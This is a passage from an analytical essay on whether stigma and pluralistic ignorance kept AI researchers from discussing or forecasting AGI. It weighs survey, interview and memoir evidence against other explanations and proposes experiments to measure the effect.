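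The rest of the list is weaker evidence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues gave detailed reasons for objecting to the term "AGI", and Bensinger acknowledged that Brooks had argued openly for gradual change. Researchers who say that forecasting isn't their job may be right. Bensinger read almost every response short of agreement as avoidance, and he didn't count how often he encountered each one. He also believed that AGI would probably end in disaster and wanted researchers to say so, which would have made their silence seem stranger to him than to most people.

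In a later post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, he put less weight on embarrassment. The most common attitude, he now wrote, was that of people who hadn't thought much about AGI, or who saw reasons both to worry and not to, and who assumed that nothing needed to change until the evidence was overwhelming. He thought they were confusing cautious predictions with cautious decisions. A cautious forecast of a new toll bridge's revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge to hold ten times as many as expected. Researchers who see themselves only as predictors leave out extreme possibilities because they sound extreme, which may be a mistake but doesn't require any fear for their reputations.

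### A subject without a home

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who wanted machine learning researchers to work on AI safety, wrote in 2022 that discussions of AGI were "not respectable", which they blamed on the AI winters. They pointed out that physicists can discuss strange and distant possibilities without embarrassment and extrapolate a trend over several orders of magnitude. They thought AGI was more like nuclear fusion, which has a long history of overpromising. Researchers often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction, though people in companies, such as OpenAI's head Sam Altman, who had recently tweeted that AGI was "gonna be wild", could speak somewhat more freely than academics.

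The comparison with fusion supports only part of Hendrycks and Woodside's case. People joke about the dates that fusion researchers announce, but governments still fund the research and physicists still build careers on it. If AGI were like fusion, researchers would work towards it openly and only avoid naming a year. Hendrycks and Woodside described a wider taboo, and they based this claim mainly on Hendrycks's own experience. They also thought that safety researchers were unpopular partly because they had produced few good papers and a lot of complaints, which is a reaction to their work rather than stigma.

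Their account of careers does show why a junior researcher might be careful. At a leading American university, a typical doctoral student was the lead author of two papers at top conferences in five or six years, usually on a topic that an adviser's grants already covered. Peer review was also close to random. When the organisers of a major conference had two committees judge the same papers in 2014, one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. A student with so few chances to publish has good reason to avoid any topic that might give a reviewer another excuse to reject a paper.

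In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, offered an explanation for researchers' silence that doesn't depend on embarrassment, which is that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. He put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and he thought no expert consensus either contradicted or supported these figures. Forecasting transformative AI draws on neuroscience, economic history and the philosophy of probability, among other subjects, and no job or degree makes anyone an expert in all of them. He compared it to forecasting an election, which is a different activity from political science. He also didn't want to leave the forecasting to AI researchers, just as he wouldn't leave forecasts of climate change to companies that develop solar panels or extract oil.

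Stigma can keep a field of transformative AI forecasting from forming. Karnofsky described sceptics who would take such forecasts seriously once hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised them and reached agreement, but experts are unlikely to study a subject that nobody takes seriously. He and his colleagues had tried to find the flaws in their own view. They first asked AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state their arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute. They then wrote long technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. Karnofsky accepted that the people best able to refute the reports might have found the subject too silly to bother with. If so, the stigma protected bad forecasts from criticism as well as discouraging good ones.

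### How silence could sustain itself

If many researchers were privately interested in AGI, pluralistic ignorance could have kept them from finding one another. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that few others do. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), the psychologist Dale Miller describes an early example from a survey of American college students. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting members of racial minorities, but they wrongly believed that most other members did object, and they consistently voted against admitting them.

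For AI, the process might begin when a doctoral student reads an argument that AGI could arrive within their career and finds it plausible. At conferences, they hear nobody discuss the subject, or they hear Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. They conclude that their colleagues think the idea is silly, so they keep quiet. The next student to wonder about AGI hears one fewer person discuss it and comes to the same conclusion. Miller describes something similar in lectures, where confused students see no raised hands and assume that everyone else has understood.

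People can also overestimate how common a view is, because they judge a large group by its most visible members, who are often not typical. Students at Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were because the most liberal ones were the loudest. Similarly, a newcomer who learned about machine learning from social media in 2026 might overestimate how many researchers expect AGI soon.

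In his 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the AI field to people sitting in a room full of smoke. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about the fire. He pointed out that they react readily to a fire alarm, although smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. The alarm makes it socially safe to leave, and he expected nothing to do the same for AGI.

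Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, thought Yudkowsky had overstated the paralysis. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and people sitting with the actors still stayed in the room. She also noted that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation, that people see others looking calm and conclude there is no danger. On that view, researchers in a quiet field are misled even if they have no fear of embarrassment. Grace tentatively accepted that this fear makes people less cautious in company, but she expected it to slow the spread of concern rather than stop it, because a few people speak early despite the embarrassment and make it easier for others to follow.

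*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how such a process can spread or stall. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's example was a riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others make it, and speaking openly about AGI is such a choice.

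Suppose that 100 researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The one with threshold 0 speaks whatever anyone else does. That is enough for the researcher with threshold 1 to speak, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken. If the threshold of 1 rises to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers, so nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of speakers has fallen from 100 to one.

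In general, if r(t) is the share of the group that has spoken by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the condition for everyone to speak in numbers of people. For every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The altered group fails at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold that low. A group can be much more willing to speak than this one and still stay silent. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each would speak as soon as one other person did, but nobody starts.

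In Bensinger's account of 2014, Elon Musk resembles such a starter. Bensinger thought the silence about AGI broke when Musk said offhandedly that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", not when Stephen Hawking wrote a sober essay on the danger. He thought people took Hawking's care as a sign that the subject still needed careful handling. This is one person's interpretation of a single year, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, may also have contributed.

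Taking the single missing person literally would be a mistake, because Granovetter's paper didn't test its model against real groups and assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people behave a little randomly. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one speaker has about a 45% chance of speaking at each step, while Granovetter's rule gives them no chance. With this randomness, small gaps in the thresholds mostly stopped mattering, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. It would therefore be hard to blame decades of silence in a field of thousands on a few missing people. Many researchers would have had to be unwilling to speak until many others had.

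But a high threshold doesn't show that someone is afraid. Granovetter defined the threshold as the point where the benefits of acting exceed the drawbacks, so a student who is fascinated by AGI but frightened of reviewers can have the same threshold as a secure professor who finds it mildly interesting. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. That warning applies both to sceptics who take the field's silence as a judgment on AGI and to Bensinger, who takes it as a sign of nervousness.

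### What the account predicts

If stigma has kept interested researchers quiet, more researchers should call AGI forecasting worthwhile in an anonymous questionnaire than in their talks and papers. Company leaders still showed a similar gap in July 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described them as blunter about AI's dangers in private than in public. But executives have investors and regulators to think about, so their caution may have little to do with embarrassment.

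If there is pluralistic ignorance, researchers will also underestimate their colleagues' interest. *I Want to but I Won't*, a Japanese study of paternity leave, describes a common measure that subtracts a person's own attitude from their estimate of other people's. The difference proves little for any one person, who may really be more interested than everyone else. The test is whether a group's average estimate differs from its average attitude. If 60% of researchers thought the subject worth studying but their average estimate was 30%, that would be pluralistic ignorance.

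Such a survey could easily suggest that researchers misjudge their colleagues' views when they don't. Researchers who care about AGI are probably more willing to answer questions about it, which would inflate the 60% and make accurate guesses look too low. Readers of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raised this problem when Bensinger treated the people who had answered a 2022 survey as the whole field. Accurate guesses wouldn't rule out stigma either, because researchers might know what their colleagues think and still wait for somebody else to go first, as 99 of the 100 do in Granovetter's altered group.

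The third prediction is that researchers will take up the topic once it is safe to discuss. This is hard to test because the systems that made AGI a respectable topic after 2022 also gave researchers new evidence that it might be near. A sceptic who never feared ridicule could have changed their mind and joined the discussion at the same time as a believer who had kept quiet out of fear. Better evidence would come from researchers who could show that they had been interested earlier, or from a rise in interest after a respected person spoke out but before any technical advance.

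Correcting people's guesses about what others think should also make them more willing to speak, but studies of climate change give mixed support for this. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) found that people who were worried about the climate became more willing to discuss it when they learned that others were worried too. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), a larger study led by a different Geiger, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and found that they underestimated how many of their compatriots think humans are causing climate change. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Telling people the true figure raised their willingness to speak only slightly, if at all. Neither study concerned people who might lose a job or a grant by speaking, so the effect on AI researchers could be larger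 or smaller.

### Other reasons for silence

Researchers who feel no stigma might still avoid forecasting AGI because they aren't convinced it is near, are too busy to think about it, or can't see a problem they could usefully work on. We would expect different things depending on which of these explanations is true.

| Reason for silence | Private view of the subject | Guess about colleagues | What would bring people in |
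|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma with pluralistic ignorance | Worth studying | Too little interest | Signs that speaking is safe |
| Unconvinced | Not worth studying yet | Roughly right | Evidence that AGI is near |
| Busy | Perhaps worth studying | Could be right or wrong | Time and money |
| No tractable problem | Important but unproductive | Could be right or wrong | A method that yields results |

Some evidence supports the view that researchers are simply unconvinced. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most don't worry about AI as an existential threat. But people can dismiss extinction and still expect AGI soon. Others may never have encountered the arguments. Among the 111 experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*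 (2025), the least worried were also the least familiar with work on AI safety.

One reader of Bensinger's later post suggested that many researchers distrust abstract arguments with little data behind them. They will give a probability of catastrophe when surveyed, but the number may not reflect what they believe day to day. If so, an anonymous survey could appear to reveal a hidden worry that its respondents don't have. Their silence would reflect a standard of evidence that they might apply to any other subject.

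Another reader, who had worked at a large technology company, described colleagues too absorbed in everyday technical problems to form ideas about the distant future. They found it so hard to get machine learning to do anything useful that they couldn't imagine it improving itself. Hendrycks and Woodside's figures on student careers fit this explanation about as well as they fit stigma, because someone who leads one paper every three years would have little time for a second subject even if it carried no stigma.

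Researchers may have stayed silent mainly because they had no tractable problem to work on. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, machine learning advances when researchers define a goal, find a way to measure progress towards it and compete to improve the score. Forecasting AGI offered no such score, since a forecaster might wait decades to learn who was right. New methods also kept making old ones obsolete. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that someone who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, though they thought a dataset or a group of trained researchers might have lasted. A researcher who expected AGI within their lifetime, and was not embarrassed about it, could still have had nothing to say about its date that would make a conference paper.

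## Do researchers stay away because of stigma?

A few AI researchers have said they kept quiet about AGI because they weren't sure how colleagues would react. It is much harder to show that this fear kept many people away from the subject. Surveys and interviews contain at least as much evidence of researchers who had never thought much about it, did not expect AGI soon, or saw no useful work they could do on it. Events since 2022 don't settle the question, because the subject became respectable at the same time as AI became much better.

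Most of the evidence also concerns the dangers of AI rather than when it will arrive. The two subjects overlap, since few people worry about a technology they never expect to exist. But colleagues who mocked a prediction of human extinction might not have mocked a forecast of when AI would do most paid work.

### What researchers remember

David Krueger began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, largely because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Diary of a doomer* (2026), he recalls "basically laying low" at first because he didn't know how people would take his concerns. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman, Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

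Their reaction fits the theory that stigma silences people, but other parts of the story don't. The labmate brought up superhuman AI, so the subject wasn't taboo, at least over drinks. The others seemed surprised that Krueger had any views on it. He had wondered whether experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He concluded that, with a few alarming exceptions, they hadn't thought about it.

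The arguments became more heated after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Krueger's supervisor, attributed the public's fears to reading too much science fiction. Krueger disagreed on the research group's mailing list, and a discussion of 66 replies followed, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. He remembers that virtually everyone he talked to about the danger in this period mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. Still, Bengio's 11 replies to a master's student show that he considered the subject worth discussing.

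By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. When Krueger told a stranger at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, the stranger would reply that this was cool, and that they worked on computer vision. If he asked whether they were worried, they said not really, because they mostly thought about their own research. Krueger felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs. If he was right, this was a milder form of stigma. But they may have been absorbed in their own work, since researchers respond as politely to strangers who work on bandit algorithms.

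Ridicule continued outside the field. In *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) described how the White House press secretary could not help laughing when someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone. Krueger still wondered why more experts did not speak up.

In 2022, a former researcher at a large technology company's AI lab described the pressure in more detail, in reply to Bensinger's argument about why the field avoids AGI. Mentioning AGI safety was a faux pas even over lunch, the researcher said. It distracted people from their work because the question was deep. It was rude because it implied that work they cared about was harmful in ways they had never felt responsible for. It also lowered the speaker's status by marking them as one of "those LessWrong people", after a web forum known for discussing AI risk. Listeners suspected such people of having objectionable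 politics too.

Only the loss of status is clearly stigma, since busy people resent any distraction and most people would resent a suggestion over lunch that their job endangers the world. The stigma in this account also applies to a group of people as much as to a topic, so a colleague with no connection to the forum might have made the same remark without losing status. The former researcher noticed that engineers at the company eagerly discussed fairness and pay inequality, which their friends already considered important, and concluded that they take up moral questions when others reward them for it. If so, better arguments about AGI would have achieved little until the topic's standing improved. This causal claim rests on one person's impression of one workplace.

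Memoirs like Krueger's show that ridicule happened and that at least one person held back for a while because of it, but they can't show how common this was. Krueger went on to argue about the danger "every chance I got", and he initiated the 2023 statement in which leading AI experts warned of extinction. Someone who gave up on the subject in 2013 and spent the next decade on image recognition has little reason to write about it, so published recollections may leave out the people stigma deterred. They may also leave out people who raised the subject, met only indifference and saw nothing in it worth recounting.

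### What researchers think their colleagues think

If pluralistic ignorance keeps researchers quiet, we would expect them to underestimate how many of their colleagues take AGI seriously. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to this with a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing from five ranges between 0–20% and 80–100%. One reason for asking them to guess was that a young researcher might avoid an important topic, believing that the field does not value it and that reviewers would reject the paper.

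The survey found no sign of a large hidden majority on AGI. 58% of respondents agreed that understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and their guesses about their colleagues' views divided in much the same way, so they knew the subject was controversial. The method could detect mistaken beliefs about colleagues, because respondents were badly wrong about some other subjects. For example, only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in NLP, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would.

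The accurate guesses about AGI may have been partly luck, though. Someone with no idea what colleagues think is likely to pick the middle range, and if many people do, the average guess will be near 50% whatever the true figure is. Several other results fit this pattern.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
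| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Anonymous review is worth restricting early release of papers | 63% | 51% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

Agreement with these five statements ranged over 50 percentage points, while the average guess varied by only four. Since 58% is close to the middle, respondents could have seemed well informed about AGI without being so. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. A researcher who thinks a tenth of the field cares about AGI may well stay silent, even if someone else thinks nine tenths do.

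The last row of the table may show pluralistic ignorance about research. Two thirds of respondents doubted the scientific value of most work in their own field, and they underestimated how many others did by 19 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may not voice their opinion in public, or that people who hear them take them for a small minority. So an embarrassing opinion does seem to have been more common among NLP researchers than they realised, but it was about the value of their field's work, not about AGI.

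The sample limits all these conclusions. Of the 6,323 researchers who qualified by writing at least two papers in the field's main venues within three years, 327 took part, or about 5%. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter, where people often argued about AGI. If people who cared about AGI were more likely to answer, the true share of researchers who cared about it was below the 58% the survey found, and researchers as a whole may have overestimated their colleagues' interest.

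A researcher can also think a field should prioritize a subject without wanting to work on it. The survey deliberately left "AGI" undefined, with instructions to use whatever definition respondents thought the community should adopt. Some evidently disliked the term or the focus more than the idea behind it. Although 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, almost a third of those people did not think AGI should be a priority. They accepted that transformative AI was possible and may not have objected to forecasting it under another name.

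Even researchers who know their colleagues' views may wait for someone else to speak first, as in the threshold model. The survey therefore weakens the claim that researchers stayed silent because they misjudged one another's views, but not the simpler claim that they feared the reaction of the half who disagreed.

### The reasons researchers give

Interviewers can ask people directly why they don't work on a subject. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers. Gates recruited nearly all of them from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. In the invitation, Gates asked how researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field" and did not mention AI safety, so people could not accept or decline because of that topic. But very few replied, and Gates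 thought those who did were friendlier than most.

Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, and about the same share had heard of AI safety. Gates has answers from 55 interviewees on whether they would work on AI alignment, and 13 of them were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, wanted to see the problem in existing systems first, or were too far from the frontier of research to contribute.

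Fear of losing reputation is not among the common reasons. The simplest reading of these answers is that researchers lacked a problem they knew how to work on. Still, interviewees may not have wanted to admit to worrying about their reputation, and a request for "incentives" could include wanting assurance that reviewers won't dismiss the work. Gates's question was about alignment, and a researcher who wanted to forecast the arrival of AGI would have found even fewer technical problems to work on.

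Other answers suggest that some researchers may misjudge their colleagues. Gates asked interviewees how they would change their colleagues' attitudes to AI. Of the 41 whose answers the analysts could classify, 18 wished that colleagues cared more about ethics or safety. If many people in a field each think that the others care too little, some of them are probably underestimating one another. However, the category included concerns about ordinary AI ethics, so not all 18 were thinking of AGI.

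Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment during the interview. They had either said no or given no answer. Of the people who had expressed interest, 11 answered the follow-up. If they had acted at the same rate as those who said no, about three of them would have done something new. These numbers are tiny, and the study had no comparison group of researchers who were not interviewed. Still, the results suggest that interest expressed in private is a poor guide to what a researcher will do, which matters for any argument that stigma is holding back many interested people.

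Gates tended not to ask interviewees about working on alignment if they thought AGI was impossible or rejected the arguments for danger, to avoid frustrating them. The share who were interested, 13 out of 55, therefore overstates the interest among all 97.

### Researchers who have barely heard of it

Researchers can't avoid a subject out of embarrassment if they don't know it exists. Leo Gao, an AI researcher who blogs as nablatheta, describes in *My hobby* testing his own claim that half the people at NeurIPS would not know what AGI was. At the 2024 conference, Gao asked strangers in the hall what the letters stood for, and 24 of 38 could answer.

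The result surprised people online, and some doubted it. One reader said they would have pretended not to know, to hear what the questioner would say. Another thought that nearly all AI researchers had heard the term, but that many associated it with hype and so might have walked away. Gao replied that only two people had walked away after agreeing to take part, that neither was counted in the total, and that the people who didn't know seemed confused, not dismissive. With 38 people, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 47% to 77% around the 63% figure. The sample was also not random, since it consisted of strangers who stopped to talk in a hallway. Gao repeated the poll in 2025 with 115 people.

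Even at the top of that range, nearly a quarter of attendees could not have said what "AGI" stands for, two years after ChatGPT's release. Some may have known the idea by another name, especially if they usually read about it in another language. But given the poll, it is hard to assume that every silent researcher had considered AGI and decided it was too risky to mention.

Severin Field found a similar gap in knowledge among the 111 experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He asked them about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract's figure for this doesn't match the paper's table.) But specialists often don't know one another's vocabulary, and 41% knew equally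 little about Markov random fields, which feature in machine learning courses. A smaller share, 33%, were unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself.

Field also found little open hostility to safety work. Only 17% agreed that it often slows progress and wastes time, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The last two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents agreed with both statements. Some of them were probably thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI. Others may have agreed that researchers should be concerned because that is hard to disagree with.

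The survey can't show why the people who knew least about AI safety also worried least, because three explanations would produce the same correlation. They may have been calm because they hadn't met the arguments. They may have skipped the arguments because they already found the danger implausible. Stigma could also have kept them from reading about AI safety or hearing about it at work. The sample could also exaggerate the contrast between the informed and the uninformed. Field emailed 1,090 people, about 10% replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

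The survey included an experiment. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news story that did not mention AGI, and measured their beliefs before and after. This design can show whether an argument changes people's minds, but not whether they would say so in front of their colleagues.

A larger survey suggests that many researchers have thought about AGI and doubt that current methods will lead to it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies, ran the survey for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses, two thirds of them from academics (AAAI, 2025). According to a summary by Teun van der Weij, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked about goals,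 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI.

Those answers express open disagreement and show no sign of fear. Researchers who think current approaches won't lead to AGI have an obvious reason not to estimate when they will. The survey came before the mathematical results of 2026, so these researchers may have changed their minds since. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may describe people interested in AGI rather than the whole membership. The society did not ask whether anyone had avoided the subject or lost standing by taking it up.

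The report is itself a sign that AGI has become a more respectable subject, since a society would be unlikely to give a chapter to a topic its members could not discuss openly. Bengio and Peter Norvig contributed to the AGI chapter, one of 17, and the panel that wrote the report included both Russell and Brooks, who disagree about almost everything to do with AGI.

### Did researchers come in once it was safe?

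Researchers now have more places to publish an argument about AGI. In 2024 ICML opened a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting a new result, and NeurIPS added one in 2025. Sceptics have also used the ICML track, where Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published their case against treating AGI as the field's goal.

Since the end of October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, the website where most computer scientists post papers before peer review, has accepted position papers and review articles only if a journal or conference has already peer-reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators were struggling to handle the number of such papers, many of them written with AI. The rule applies to every subject, so it is not evidence of stigma against AGI. It probably does affect forecasting more than most topics, because a forecast of transformative AI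 is usually an argument based on other people's data rather than an experiment.

Changes like these make paper counts a poor measure of interest. After October 2025, the number of new AGI position papers on the site could fall while interest stayed the same. Before then, the number could rise because the whole field was growing, so it would need to be measured as a share of all papers. A search for "AGI" would also miss work on transformative AI that avoids the term, and would pick up papers that mention it once in the introduction to make the work sound important.

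Some people who care about AGI have also stopped writing for academic venues. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger says that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, although some company employees report little more access than academics have. The time it takes to write papers also deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. A lack of academic papers therefore doesn't show whether researchers left universities for these reasons or because of ridicule.

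Even with a perfect count, there would be a larger problem. Better AI is a confounder, because it affects both the stigma and the amount of research. ChatGPT and its successors made AGI a respectable topic, but they also made its arrival more plausible, gave researchers systems to experiment on, and made employers willing to pay for the work. The new evidence, tools and jobs could each have drawn researchers in even if the stigma hadn't changed. Suppose the share of papers on the subject tripled between 2022 and 2025. Nobody could tell how much of the increase came from reduced stigma and how much from these other changes.

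The years from 2014 to 2016 provide a slightly cleaner comparison, because open mockery declined before language models impressed anyone outside the field. Bostrom's book, warnings from Hawking and Musk, and Russell's public support got people talking about the danger, and in 2016 a major machine learning conference held its first workshop on AI safety. If fear of ridicule had been the main barrier, many researchers should then have revealed an interest they had been hiding. But Krueger met people who were friendly and uninterested. Some researchers did begin working on AI safety, and it started to form as a research area, but in his account the field as a whole became convinced that the problems it studied were real only after large language models appeared.

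This is only weak evidence against stigma as the main explanation, because it relies on one man's memory of his conversations and the subject was still not fully respectable in 2016. Bengio had softened but still thought there were more pressing problems. Krueger remembers that deep learning researchers dismissed Russell, the most respected insider to speak up, as a representative of an older style of AI.

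### Topics that other scientists avoided

Climate science had a similar taboo, and its end is easier to interpret. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with sulphur particles in the upper atmosphere. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested it in the 1970s, but most climate scientists avoided it for decades, partly because they feared that talk of a technical fix would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay calling for serious research. Some colleagues had argued against publishing it. Research papers on geoengineering multiplied in the following years, and in 2017 Crutzen and Mark Lawrence looked back on the essay in an article with "breaking the taboo" in its title.

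The essay contained no technical breakthrough. The idea was about thirty years old, and scientists could have run the same climate models on it in 2005. But now a scientist with impeccable standing had said in public that the subject deserved study. This makes the case better evidence than any from AI that stigma can hold back research, and that one respected person can weaken that stigma.

The geoengineering case still doesn't isolate the effect of breaking the taboo. Rising emissions and disappointing climate negotiations would have increased interest in geoengineering even without Crutzen. The taboo also hadn't been complete, since a few scientists had modelled the idea before he wrote. And the reasons for silence differed, because climate scientists thought discussing geoengineering could do harm, while the AI researchers whom Nilsson and Bensinger described worried about looking silly.

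Before 2023, AI had no equivalent of Crutzen. Hawking and Musk were outsiders, and many deep learning researchers treated Russell as one. The closest parallel came that year, when Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, and Bengio publicly warned of the dangers. By then ChatGPT was already in use around the world, so any effect of their standing is hard to separate from the effect of the technology.

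In 2005, the sociologist Joanna Kempner and two colleagues published a more direct study of research that scientists choose not to do. They interviewed 41 researchers at leading American universities, in fields ranging from neuroscience and genetics to sociology and computer science. Many of the researchers felt more constrained by unwritten rules than by laws and regulations. They often learned of such a rule only when somebody broke it and journalists, activists or colleagues reacted. Some had dropped or changed projects to avoid trouble.

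So scientists do sometimes admit to avoiding a topic if an interviewer asks them about it. Gates asked AI researchers whether they would work on alignment, which people are likely to answer by talking about their skills and interests. Kempner's team asked about constraints. This difference may explain much of why embarrassment came up in the answers to Kempner's team but not in the answers to Gates.

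Kempner later studied a case in which the pressure had a known starting date. In 2003 American politicians and a conservative group publicly attacked more than 150 scientists who held government grants, mostly for research on sex, drugs and HIV. Kempner surveyed about 80 of them. Around half said that they now removed controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter said that they had dropped whole topics. Those are large effects on established scientists who already had funding. But the scientists were reporting their own behaviour after the event, and the survey had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been attacked. A threat from Congress to cut off funding is also much more serious than mild ridicule from colleagues.

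AI researchers who feared ridicule might also have avoided the term "AGI" while still working on the question, as Nilsson did when he asked what share of jobs machines could do. Stigma would then have changed titles and abstracts more than the research itself, and a count of papers about "AGI" would have missed this work.

### How to measure the effect

Stigma was probably one of several reasons researchers stayed away, but the size of its effect is unknown. Some AI researchers were ridiculed when they discussed AGI, and at least a few held back because of it. Experience in other sciences makes it plausible that more did. The surveys contain no evidence that many NLP researchers in 2022 misjudged their colleagues' interest in AGI, though the survey design was too coarse to rule this out. Researchers' own reports also support other explanations, namely ignorance, doubt and the lack of a tractable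 problem.

An experiment could estimate how much stigma keeps researchers away by changing only whether colleagues can see a researcher's choice. Suppose a funder offers small grants to several hundred machine learning researchers. Each can apply to work on either a forecast of when AI will be able to do most paid work or an ordinary problem in their own field. The money, instructions and reading material are the same for everyone. A coin toss for each researcher decides whether the funder will publish their name and topic if they apply or keep them confidential. If more people choose the forecast when their choice is confidential, fear of being seen is keeping some researchers away from it.

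People may prefer privacy for any unusual choice, so the experiment needs a control. Other researchers would choose between an ordinary problem and a forecast that is just as speculative but carries no stigma, such as the world's demand for electricity in 2060. Suppose 30% choose the AI forecast in private and 20% in public, a gap of 10 points. If the gap for electricity is 2 points, the remaining 8 points are an estimate of the stigma attached to forecasting AI.

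To detect a fall from 30% to 20% reliably, the funder would need about 290 people in each group, and more than twice as many in each to compare the gap with the one for electricity. That is far more than Field or Gates recruited, though money would help with recruitment. The funder could also tell another group, before they choose, what share of their colleagues had privately called the subject worth studying. If that information raised public applications, pluralistic ignorance would be part of the explanation. If it raised only private applications, it would have made the topic seem more worthwhile but no safer.

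A second experiment could test whether reviewers penalize papers for being about AGI. Volunteer reviewers would each receive one of two versions of a paper, with identical methods and results. One version would be presented as a forecast of AGI, and the other as a forecast of how fast AI will automate particular tasks. Lower scores for the AGI version would suggest that reviewers do penalize the subject. Some might object that "AGI" is vague, which is fair criticism rather than stigma, so both versions would have to define their target in exactly the same terms.

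Neither experiment could show what happened in 2005 or 2013, when the stigma was probably stronger. For part of the more recent past, researchers could use the public archive of the ICLR conference, which includes reviews of rejected papers. They could check whether submissions that discussed AGI received lower scores than otherwise similar ones, and whether the gap shrank before or after ChatGPT. However, the archive contains only submitted papers, so it would miss the strongest stigma, which would have stopped people from writing such papers at all.

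## Does social pressure change the forecasts people publish?

People who publish forecasts despite the stigma may still pick a more respectable number. They might knowingly give a date they don't believe, or keep adjusting their assumptions until the answer feels reasonable, without asking why it does. Forecasters report pressure towards both later and earlier dates, but there is little evidence of how much it changes their numbers. The most debated case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", and ordinary error explains most of what went wrong there.

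### Why forecasters might give later dates

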